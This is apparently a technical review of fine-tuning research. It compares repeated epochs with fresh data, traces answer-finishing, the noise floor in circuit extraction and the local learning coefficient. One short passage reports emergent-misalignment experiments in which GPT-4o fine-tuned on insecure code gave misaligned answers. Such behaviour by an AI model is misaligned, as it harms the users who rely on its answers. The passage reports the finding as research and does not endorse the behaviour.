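The stopping signal needs a correction for small models. Qwen3-4B scored best at 8 epochs, when its token accuracy was 96.1%. Its score had fallen from 29.1% to 22.9% by the time token accuracy reached 100%, and later fell to 12.4%, so waiting for perfect token accuracy would have meant training too long. Qwen3-8B also peaked just before full memorization, while Olmo3-7B's score didn't fall with further training. The signal hasn't been tested on a model or dataset that wasn't used to find it.

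A rise in the loss on held-out examples, the usual signal to stop training, would have been a much worse guide. In the Olmo3-7B runs, that loss rose substantially with the number of epochs while the test scores improved. The loss is high when a model gives low probability to the exact wording of a held-out solution. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.30, the loss for that word is 1.2, and if it gives 0.05, the loss is 3.0. A model that has become more confident in its own way of solving problems can therefore have a much higher loss and still reach the right answer. Conversely, in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), the last epochs of LoRA runs lowered the loss without changing how the model ranked the candidate words.

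### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the improvement may come from the simple skill of producing the marker that ends an answer. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off any answer that ran past 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer usually scores nothing, however good its reasoning. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch of training and about 89% after 32 epochs.

The researchers broke down the GPQA results for three of the Olmo3-7B runs, with 792 answers each.

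| Epochs | Examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy tripled between 1 and 16 epochs, and so did the share of finished answers. Among finished answers, accuracy didn't improve at all. On this test, learning to finish accounts for the whole gain. (The overall figures are a few points higher than the GPQA results in the paper's main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

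A selection effect could hide some improvement in reasoning. If the single-pass model finished mostly the easy questions, 43% correct on those is a weaker performance than 41% on nearly all questions. Comparing the models on the same questions would help. A better check would be to interrupt every unfinished answer at the token limit, add a phrase asking for the final choice, and score that choice. Kopiczko and colleagues give no such breakdown for the mathematics problems, so it is unknown how much of the gain there comes from finishing.

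Every update in these runs used one complete trace, so each run on the diagonal, including the single-pass run, contained 51,200 endings. In the repeated runs, the model saw the same few endings many times and learned to end its answers far more reliably. Perhaps a model can recognize the end of a solution only once it has learned to follow the solution closely, and a single pass isn't enough for that. This is a guess, and the researchers say they found no definitive causal mechanism.

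Another of their experiments suggests that the model was learning the form of a reasoned answer more than its content. They sorted the traces by whether the final answer was right and trained on each kind separately. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA and the one trained on right answers scored 23.4%. The two models scored within three points of each other on both mathematics tests. The researchers suggest that the traces with wrong answers may come from harder problems and so contain more useful reasoning. The result also resembles the reinforcement learning run in which rewarding an absurd answer still improved a Qwen model's mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues think repetition may draw out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

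They also used a broad multiple-choice knowledge test to check for damage to other abilities. Training repeatedly on 200 examples lowered the score, but a single pass over a larger set with the same number of updates lowered it more.

### Two epochs and fresh examples

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, instead recommend adding fresh examples and keeping the number of epochs near two. They work at Baseten, a company that tunes models for customers, and used four private datasets from customers' tasks. For each task, they had built an automated judge with the customer and kept only training answers that passed it.

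Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. In every case the loss on held-out examples reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A smaller Qwen model overfitted even more.

In a follow-up with LoRA, the researchers trained on 10,000 unique examples instead of making more passes over 5,000, keeping the total number of examples seen the same. Held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. It fell by another 5.9% when they went from 10,000 to 15,000 examples. The 5.9% figure covers 18 comparisons, which matches six model-task combinations at three epoch settings, so the runs on 15,000 examples probably also got more updates.

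The judge's scores don't support stopping at two epochs as clearly as the loss does. With 5,000 examples, the score on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs. The stronger argument for stopping is the decline in general instruction-following, which O'Neill and colleagues measured with IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before tuning. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. The decline appeared in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, and LoRA didn't prevent it.

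### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Pretrained only | Probably instruction-tuned |
| Training answers | Up to 10,000 tokens | About 130 to 3,000 tokens on average |
| Most updates in a run | 51,200 | About 7,500 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 to 0.00003 | About 0.001 for LoRA, 0.00003 for all weights |
| Main measures | Accuracy on public reasoning tests | Held-out loss, customers' judges, IFEval |
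| Repetition compared at an equal budget | Up to 128 epochs against 1 | Twice the epochs on half the examples |

The entry on instruction tuning is an inference. O'Neill and colleagues call their starting models base models, but an IFEval score of 0.78 is far higher than one would expect from pretraining alone. The maximum number of updates is based on the smallest batch size they tried, which was eight.

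The disagreement is partly about which measure to trust. Held-out loss rose with repetition in both studies, but task performance fell only in the Qwen models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained past the point of memorization. If they had selected runs by held-out loss, they might also have recommended few epochs.

The starting model probably matters too. A pretrained model that doesn't finish its answers can gain a lot from learning to do so, and it has little instruction-following ability to lose. An instruction-tuned model already finishes its answers and follows instructions, so more repetition can improve only its performance on the customer's task and may damage its other abilities.

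*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports the result on reasoning traces with a larger model. It trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates in batches of 32, with either 8 epochs over 2,500 examples or 1 epoch over 20,000. The 8-epoch run did substantially better across different tests. But this was again a pretrained model with long traces, so we can't tell which of the two conditions makes repetition useful. Finding out would require training an instruction-tuned model on long traces and a pretrained one on short answers, each at several points along the same diagonal.

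The instruction-following results also don't separate repetition from training length, because eight epochs take four times as many updates as two. On a broad knowledge test, Kopiczko and colleagues compared runs of equal length and found that repetition did less harm than new data. But that test only compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, so it wouldn't detect a model whose written responses had stopped following instructions.

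Learning rate may explain some of the damage, because both groups picked their rates using single-epoch runs, and a rate that suits one epoch may be too high for eight. O'Neill and colleagues ran one eight-epoch test on the customer-support task with a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one. The held-out loss hardly changed, but the IFEval score was 0.15, compared with 0.39 with decay. So part of the damage came from training for a long time at a high rate, regardless of the data.

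### Tasks where variety matters more

In their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 500, 2,000 or 6,000 unique examples of insecure code, using the same number of updates for each. A model with 500 examples therefore saw each one twelve times as often as a model with 6,000. The models trained on fewer unique examples gave misaligned answers less often.

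Here, repeating a few examples did not match training on many unique ones. The code-trained models had to answer open questions unlike anything in their training data, whereas the reasoning models had to do roughly what the traces did, which is to reason at length and then answer. Repeating a small set many times may teach the model what those examples have in common without making it more likely to cause harm in general. Low variety seems to limit side effects in this case, but it isn't dependable protection, since Askin and colleagues also produced a high rate of misalignment with a small set.

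A small reinforcement learning experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for correct answers that were shorter than its earlier correct answers to the same problem. The table shows accuracy and length averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Problems seen, counting repeats | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
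|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.1% | 7,710 |
| 2,000 problems, 5 epochs | 10,000 | 62.2% | 3,937 |
| 500 problems, 10 epochs | 5,000 | 65.3% | 5,755 |
| 100 problems, 10 epochs | 1,000 | 65.2% | 7,063 |

The model changed less when trained on smaller sets. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of questions, but the runs on smaller sets were also shorter, which alone could explain the pattern. For every thousand problems seen, the 100-problem run shortened answers the most, by about 650 tokens, compared with 390 in the 500-problem run and 380 in the 2,000-problem run.

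Earlier work on scaling offered reasons to expect that small sets would go far in a pretrained model. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much extra Python code a model without pretraining would need to match one that had been through pretraining on ordinary text. For small datasets, they found that pretraining multiplies the amount of fine-tuning data by roughly

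$$\frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{D_F^{\,1-\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_F$ is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiments. For a 40-million-parameter model and 300,000 characters of Python, the multiplier was about 1,000. With their value of 0.18 for $\alpha$, ten times as much fine-tuning data makes the multiplier about 6.6 times smaller. They stopped every run at the point where the loss was best, so they couldn't have seen the kind of gain that Kopiczko and colleagues found after the loss had begun to rise.

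How much repetition helps also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Fauber (2024), in *Pretrained Generative Language Models as General Learning Frameworks for Sequence-Based Tasks*, trained a 125-million-parameter model to turn a coded description of a molecule into its systematic chemical name, which the pretrained model never got right. More epochs helped with both 10,000 and 100,000 examples, but the gains leveled off after 20 to 40 epochs. The model needed at least 100,000 examples to get a reasonable share of names exactly right. It had to learn naming rules it didn't know, and repeating 10,000 molecules didn't cover the cases it was missing.

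More data isn't always better, however, even for knowledge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), models did best after fine-tuning on 240 examples, and larger sets risked making them worse. That comparison varied the number of examples but didn't test repeating them.

### The circuits of a model trained on 400 examples

None of these studies looked at the models' circuits. O'Neill and colleagues came closest by measuring sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the trained weights shift slightly in a random direction, but this doesn't show which components the model uses for a task. In their epoch runs, sharper solutions tended to score higher on the trained task and lower on IFEval, though the correlations were weak (0.34 and −0.19).

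The 400-example, 128-epoch run would be a good one to examine because it is close to the 100-epoch name-picking run in both epochs and updates but teaches a much broader skill. If it and the single pass over 51,200 examples start with the same 400 examples in the same order, the two runs are identical for the first 400 updates. Any difference between their circuits must arise after that, when one model repeats those examples and the other keeps getting new ones.

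The three views of fine-tuning make different predictions about these two runs.

If long training strengthens existing circuits, the pretrained model's circuits should perform the same functions after 128 epochs but affect the output more. The model trained on repeated examples might finish more answers because training strengthened an existing mechanism that recognizes the end of a text. The single-pass model should have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

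The late-replacement view predicts that a circuit for memorized answers takes over some time after the model fits its training set, especially if 400 examples fall below the critical dataset size. Qwen3-4B's decline looks a little like this, because the model had memorized its training answers and then got steadily worse on new problems. But Kopiczko and colleagues used no weight decay, so Varma and colleagues' explanation for lost circuits doesn't apply. The runs along the diagonal also change the number of examples and epochs together, so the decline doesn't show what happens over time within one run. Olmo3-7B, trained the same way, showed no decline.

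Early rewiring is harder to define, because "early" in this view could refer to epochs or updates. The learning rate climbs to its full value over the first 5,120 updates, or 10% of the budget. The 400-example run reaches only about 8% of the full rate by the end of its first epoch and completes nearly 13 epochs before the climb ends. If circuits mostly change during the first epoch, this run's circuits would have to change while its weights are barely moving. If they change over the first few thousand updates, the two runs should rewire at about the same time.

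Researchers could test these predictions by saving both Olmo3-7B models at updates 400, 5,120, 12,800, 25,600 and 51,200, and doing the same for Qwen3-4B, where something evidently goes wrong. They would again need several different sets of 400 examples. Kopiczko and colleagues trained each of their models on one GPU in at most a day, so the circuit analysis would probably take more effort than the training.

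Tracing a circuit through thousands of tokens of reasoning isn't practical, but two small tasks would cover much of what that reasoning requires. One is short arithmetic on new numbers, provided that the pretrained model already does it well. The other is deciding when to stop. Researchers could measure how much more strongly the model prefers the end marker over its next-best token after a complete solution than after the same solution with the final answer cut off. For both tasks, they would find the circuit in the pretrained model and run the tests for reorganization on each saved model.

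If the old arithmetic circuit still works alone at update 51,200 and disabling it ruins the arithmetic, 128 passes have left it in place. If disabling it ruins arithmetic in the single-pass model but not in the repeated model, repetition has caused the replacement, since both runs had the same number of updates. The stopping task could come out differently because the pretrained model may have no working circuit for ending a long chain of reasoning. Both runs would then have to build one, and comparing them would show whether 400 examples and 51,200 examples lead to the same circuit.

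## Whether measured circuit change is real change

The strengthening view and the early-rewiring view rest on different methods as well as different tasks. Chhabra and colleagues traced the name-picking heads by hand and worked out what each one did. Wang, Hu and colleagues scored every edge automatically, kept the top 5%, and counted how many entered or left between checkpoints. Each method makes the result it produced more likely. A search that starts from known roles tends to find heads that fill them, and a count of edges above a cut-off registers a change whenever a score crosses it.

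Fine-tuning studies rarely report how much a circuit seems to change when the model hasn't changed. That figure is needed to tell how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

### The noise floor

If researchers extract a circuit twice from the same model, with different example sentences or a different random seed, they usually get somewhat different edges. This difference is the noise floor for measuring circuit change. Circuits from two different checkpoints will rarely overlap more than two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint.

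Suppose that a circuit has 1,000 edges both before and after fine-tuning, and that the two versions have a Jaccard similarity of 0.54.

| Comparison | Similarity | Edges shared | Edges replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.54 | 701 | 299 |
| Same model twice, noisy method | 0.60 | 750 | 250 |
| Same model twice, steady method | 0.90 | 947 | 53 |

With the noisy method, about 250 of the 299 replacements would have appeared without any training. The other 49 could easily disappear with another set of examples, so an overlap of 0.54 is weak evidence that training changed the circuit. With the steady method, training probably accounts for nearly 250 replacements. These estimates are rough because noise and training can affect the same edges. The spread of overlaps across repeated extractions also matters, as well as their average. If the overlap between two extractions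 from one model ranges from 0.50 to 0.70, a single value of 0.54 doesn't show that training changed anything.

Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges have an expected similarity of about 0.026, so almost any two real circuits will score well above chance.

### How much circuits vary when the model stays the same

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how similar circuits are when the data changes but the model does not. They tested three language tasks in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity between two circuits was 0.56 when they redrew examples from the same dataset with replacement (bootstrapping), 0.79 with newly generated datasets, and 0.80 with reworded prompts. A similarity of 0.54 between checkpoints would therefore be ordinary under bootstrapping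 but notably low compared with the results for new datasets or reworded prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

The variation starts with the scores of individual edges, which differ from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, a score averaged over 100 prompts still has an error of about 10%. A top-5% circuit in Pythia-1.4B has more than 11,000 edges, and any edge whose true score lies within 10% of the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit by chance.

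The two Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. Mousavi and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama when they reported that most of a circuit's edges had been replaced after one epoch, so it is especially important to compare their figure with a noise floor. The floor that Méloux and colleagues measured doesn't apply directly, because their Llama circuits had only 3 to 33 edges in the settings they list, while Mousavi and colleagues kept 50,000.

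Better scoring removes some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by an average slope. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply the slope at each step by the activation's change during that step, then add the results. Suppose an activation changes by 1, all in the first of two steps, and the slope is 1 in that step and 0 in the other. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 0.5, while their method gives it 1, which is its actual effect. Across four samples of 1,000 sentences, the circuits their method found overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

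*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes another remedy, a procedure that abstains on components it can't reliably classify as in or out of the circuit. Over 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. The models were image classifiers, and the runs apparently differed only in the procedure's random choices, which is an easier test than drawing new examples. Still, the result suggests that the cut-off creates much of the instability.

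A harder problem is that the measured circuit depends on how the prompts are worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Researchers usually average edge scores over many templates, so fine-tuning could change the averaged circuit just by improving performance on one template more than another, even if the model still used the same circuit for each template.

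### Differences between methods and settings

Changing the extraction method affects the measured circuit more than changing the examples does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, a related method that computes its gradients by different rules. For the same model and task, the sets of heads and MLPs found by the two methods had a similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

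In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of EAP-IG on a task about years, and the similarity to their reference circuit fell to 0.086. Part of that drop came from the circuits' different sizes. One had 28 edges and the other 10, and they shared 3. Even if the smaller circuit had lain entirely inside the larger, the similarity would have been only 0.36.

Differences in circuit size also explain much of the disagreement reported in the most sweeping critique of circuit discovery. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of versions of the name-picking analysis on GPT-2 small, using only settings from published implementations. The median pair of circuits had a similarity of 0.04. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, about a third had only 10, and a 10-edge circuit can't have a similarity above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one.

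Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible. This part of the critique holds up better. The responsible layers were early in about 48% of the analyses and late in 44%. Even among circuits of equal size, two analyses gave different layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for randomly drawn circuits. Statements about where fine-tuning changes a model, such as that new edges appear mostly in the middle layers, may depend on the analysis settings in the same way. Changing the random seed, which determined the example prompts, barely changed the statements. This is mildly reassuring for studies that hold every setting fixed across checkpoints, but it doesn't help in comparing one such study with another. Mahale's preprint covers one model and one task.

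Faithfulness can mislead too, because it divides by the full model's score. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found sentences on which a circuit seemed very unfaithful only because the full model barely preferred the right answer. Fine-tuning changes this divisor. When the name-picking circuit's share of the logit difference rose from 87% to 98%, the part it missed also grew, from about 0.46 to 0.59. The old circuit had not become more complete, and its share rose only because the total grew.

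### The robustness test for the arithmetic circuits

Wang, Hu and colleagues checked how stable their arithmetic circuits were in the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and a model with random weights. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems used for extraction, for instance by turning 7 + 12 into 7 + 15, or 12 + 7 into 12 − 7. They then extracted each circuit again and computed its edge similarity to the original. The circuits of both trained models were much more stable than those of the random model.

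This is good evidence that EAP-IG finds real structure even in a model that gets most answers wrong, but it doesn't establish how much change to expect between checkpoints. The test covered only the two ends of training, and it kept the scoring method and the 5% cut-off fixed. At the lowest setting, 90% of the problems were identical in both extractions, which inflates the similarity. Wang, Hu and colleagues reported no repeated extractions from fresh samples, so their counts of changed edges have no baseline.

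The comparison would be easy to make, because replacing the numbers in a problem is almost the same as drawing a new problem. If two circuits extracted from an unchanged model have a similarity of 0.79, about 12% of the edges in the first are missing from the second, and about as many are new. The change-rate formula would record this as a 23% change. At a similarity of 0.56, it would record 56%.

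Constant noise can't explain why the counts of changed edges fell during training, so some of the early change is probably real. But the noise may not have been constant. Edge scores may be weak and inconsistent when a model can barely do a task, then become steadier as its accuracy rises. In that case, the counts would fall even if training had stopped replacing edges or had never replaced many. Separating these explanations requires measuring the noise floor at every checkpoint.

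### Reuse and necessity

Li and Subramani asked whether circuits describe a task at all. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and built the task circuit from the components that appear in at least a given share of these, usually half. Reuse is the average fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Necessity measures how much more damage the model suffers from losing the task circuit than from losing a random set of components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLPs:

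$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of full model}}$$

If the full model scores 90%, the model without the random set 70%, and the model without the circuit 25%, necessity is 50%.

When each example's circuit was the top 10% of heads and MLPs by EAP-IG score, median reuse was 88.6%. For most tasks, disabling the task circuit did more damage than disabling the random set. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. When circuits were made of individual neurons instead of whole components, this gap was 29.4 points, but median reuse was only 3.9%.

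The same MLPs appear in almost every circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Circuits extracted before and after fine-tuning will therefore share many nodes whether or not the model still does the task the same way. The disabling test also needs a stricter control. If disabling a name-picking circuit ruins name-picking in a tuned model, researchers should check that disabling an addition circuit doesn't ruin it just as badly.

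High reuse doesn't guarantee that a circuit matters. When the task was to evaluate expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the component circuits had high reuse but low necessity.

### Name-picking at the end of OLMo's pretraining

Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used eight checkpoints from the main stage and two from short final stages. Each final stage continued from the main stage for about 51 billion tokens of curated data while the learning rate fell. At every checkpoint they re-extracted the circuits with EAP-IG, using 500 examples per task.

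For this analysis, a component had to appear in at least 95% of the examples' circuits to count as part of the task circuit. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. For name-picking, it then settled at 19% to 26% and fell to 7% after the final stages. When each example's circuit was made up of the top 30% of components, necessity for name-picking was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, then fell to 9% to 13% after the final stages.

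The drop in necessity looks like the late reorganization that the grokking analogy predicts, but it fits a replacement of the circuit only if the extraction method missed the new one. Li and Subramani measured the necessity of the circuit they had just extracted from each checkpoint, never of an earlier one. If the final stages had moved name-picking to a new set of components, the new extraction should have found them, and removing them should have done just as much damage.

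Growing redundancy explains it more naturally. If the model acquired several ways to pick the name, disabling the components common to nearly all examples would leave others working. GPT-2 small already has such backup heads, and the fall in reuse also suggests that different sentences came to depend on different components.

The drop could also come from the measurement. Necessity is the accuracy left after disabling a random set of components minus the accuracy left after disabling the circuit, so it falls if disabling the random set does more damage. Suppose the full model always scores 100% and disabling the circuit always leaves 30%. If disabling the random set leaves 90% before the final stages and 42% after them, necessity falls from 60% to 12% even though disabling the circuit does the same damage as before. Li and Subramani warn that OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, so removing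 even a handful at random substantially reduces its accuracy. After the final stages, the full model scored 93% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colors, but removing a random set at the 30% setting left between 38% and 63%.

At that setting, a fair random set may not exist. In Llama-3.2-3B, an example's circuit for name-picking contained 27 of the 28 MLPs on average. If OLMo's circuits are similar, very few MLPs remain outside them to match the ones inside. The task circuit also shrinks when the examples agree less, and disabling a smaller circuit does less damage.

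Redundancy and a more damaging control seem more likely than replacement, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could settle much of this by disabling, in the final models, the circuit identified at the end of the main stage, comparing the result with many random sets, and reporting each accuracy separately. In any case, the change came with new data and a falling learning rate, after trillions of tokens in which necessity stayed high, so it isn't evidence that training length alone rewires a circuit.

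### A minimal protocol

A study that claims fine-tuning changed a circuit, or left it alone, should do at least the following on the same set of checkpoints:

1. Extract the circuit with automatic edge scoring at every checkpoint, at least five times, from fresh examples with the same mix of templates. Five extractions at each of two checkpoints give 10 comparisons within each checkpoint and 25 between them. Change has occurred if the similarities between checkpoints fall clearly below those within them.
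2. Hold circuit size fixed, and repeat the comparison with one other size and one other scoring method.
3. Trace the main heads by hand and record what each attends to and writes, including heads that weren't in the original circuit.
4. Run the original circuit alone in each later model, and report the shortfall in absolute terms as well as the percentage.
5. Disable the original circuit in each later model. Compare the damage with that from many random sets of the same size and type, and from the circuit of an unrelated task.

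The quickest test would use the name-picking model, because researchers already know the heads in its circuit. They could apply the top-5% method to its checkpoints from 1 to 100 epochs. If edge replacement is well above the noise floor while the original circuit still produces nearly all of the logit difference, then edge counts can indicate rewiring even when the old mechanism survives, and the arithmetic result is much weaker evidence of reorganization. If edge replacement stays close to the noise floor, the method can identify a stable circuit, and the larger changes in arithmetic probably reflect a task that the model still had to learn. Tracing the arithmetic circuit by hand through Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads and 24 MLPs would take far longer.

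## The local learning coefficient as a detector of reorganization

Extracting a circuit at every checkpoint is slow, and noise in the extraction can hide the change researchers are looking for. A quantity they could compute throughout a run without knowing the circuit would show them which checkpoints to examine more closely. The main candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how complex a trained solution is and, unlike circuit stability, doesn't require extracting any circuits. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

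### The room around a solution

Suppose that training has reached weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss. Some small changes to the weights raise the loss, and others leave it alone. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does this volume:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

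Here $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out and each halving of $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. A low value means that the weights can vary a lot with little increase in loss.

In a quadratic bowl, the loss is $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Each weight affects the loss and adds one half to $\lambda$.

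If the loss is $w^4$, the minimum is flatter. The loss stays below $\epsilon$ for any $w$ between $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

If the loss is $u^2v^2$, either weight can move freely while the other is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below $\epsilon$ on a share $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon)$ of the area. This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and a multiplicity of 2, although there are two weights.

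| Loss | $\lambda$ | Share of weights with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 1 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 10% | 1% |
| $u^2v^2$ | 1/2 | 33% | 5.6% |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 32% | 10% |

The cross also describes a network with a backup. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of an output $a + b - ab$ with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero makes it 0. With $u = a - 1$ and $v = b - 1$, the squared error is $u^2v^2$. If researchers freeze $b$ at 1 and vary only $a$, the output never changes, so they measure an LLC of zero. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups are arranged similarly, so measuring one head at a time could make both look unimportant.

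If the loss is $\tfrac12 s^2(\theta - 1)^2$, then $\lambda$ is 1/2 for every strength $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by $s^2/2$, which can be tiny or enormous. The LLC reflects the number of constraints but not how much each one matters. Fine-tuning that only amplified a circuit's effect would therefore leave the exact LLC unchanged, which is the right behavior for a detector of reorganization. But the exact LLC would also stay the same if fine-tuning replaced a circuit with an equally complex one, so it would not detect that reorganization.

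### Estimating the coefficient with noise

Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by shaking the weights. They start at a checkpoint and take many small steps, each of which combines a push down the loss gradient with random noise. The procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). An extra term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint like a spring. In the long run, the sampled weights follow the distribution

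$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\gamma$ is the strength of the spring. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how firmly the sampler keeps to low losses. In a quadratic bowl, each direction adds an average of $1/(2n\beta)$ to the loss, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives one half per direction, as it should.

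*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) lists a full set of settings for estimating the coefficient in one kind of small transformer: eight independent chains of 4,000 steps, keeping only the last 1,500 steps of each, with batches of 1,024, a step size of 0.00005, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$.

The spring distorts the count. A direction with curvature $\mu$ (how steeply the loss bends upward along it) contributes

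$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

With the settings above, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 counts for 0.48, and one with a curvature of 0.0001 counts for 0.12. The exact LLC doesn't depend on the size of the curvature, but the estimate does, and amplification changes the curvature.

The name-picking model shows how large this effect could be. For a choice between two names, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right name. This curvature is 0.027 at GPT-2 small's original odds of about 35 to 1, and 0.00001, or 2,700 times lower, at the odds of 100,000 to 1 that it reached after three epochs. Even if each weight now moved the logit difference three times as far, which would raise the curvature with respect to the weights ninefold, that curvature would still be 300 times lower than before fine-tuning.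 The estimate on name-picking sentences could therefore fall sharply even if the same heads still did the same jobs.

### When a more complex solution wins

Singular learning theory also predicts when a model should switch from one solution to another. The prediction concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible weights and favors those that fit the data. The probability of the region around a solution is proportional to the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ over that region. Most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

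$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower $\lambda$ wins for any number of examples. When a more complex solution fits better, it wins once

$$n\,\Delta L > \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ is its extra complexity. Suppose that its loss is 0.01 lower and its $\lambda$ is 50 higher.

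| Examples | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simpler |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | equal |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 610 | more complex |

Doubling the loss gap to 0.02 lowers the threshold to about 25,000 examples. Cutting it to 0.001 raises the threshold to about 670,000.

This resembles the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues found in addition networks, but the penalty here depends on the scarcity of good weights instead of their size. It may also explain why GPT-2 small kept its name-picking circuit. The old circuit already fitted the sentences almost perfectly, so a more complex replacement could hardly improve the fit.

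### Why 54,500 examples are not 54,500 updates

In the formula, $n$ counts independent examples. Fifty passes over 4,000 examples still give $n = 4{,}000$, where the gain from the better fit is 40 and the penalty for the extra complexity is 415. By this argument, the simpler solution remains favored however long training lasts, unless repetition widens the gap in training loss, which can happen when the model memorizes the answers.

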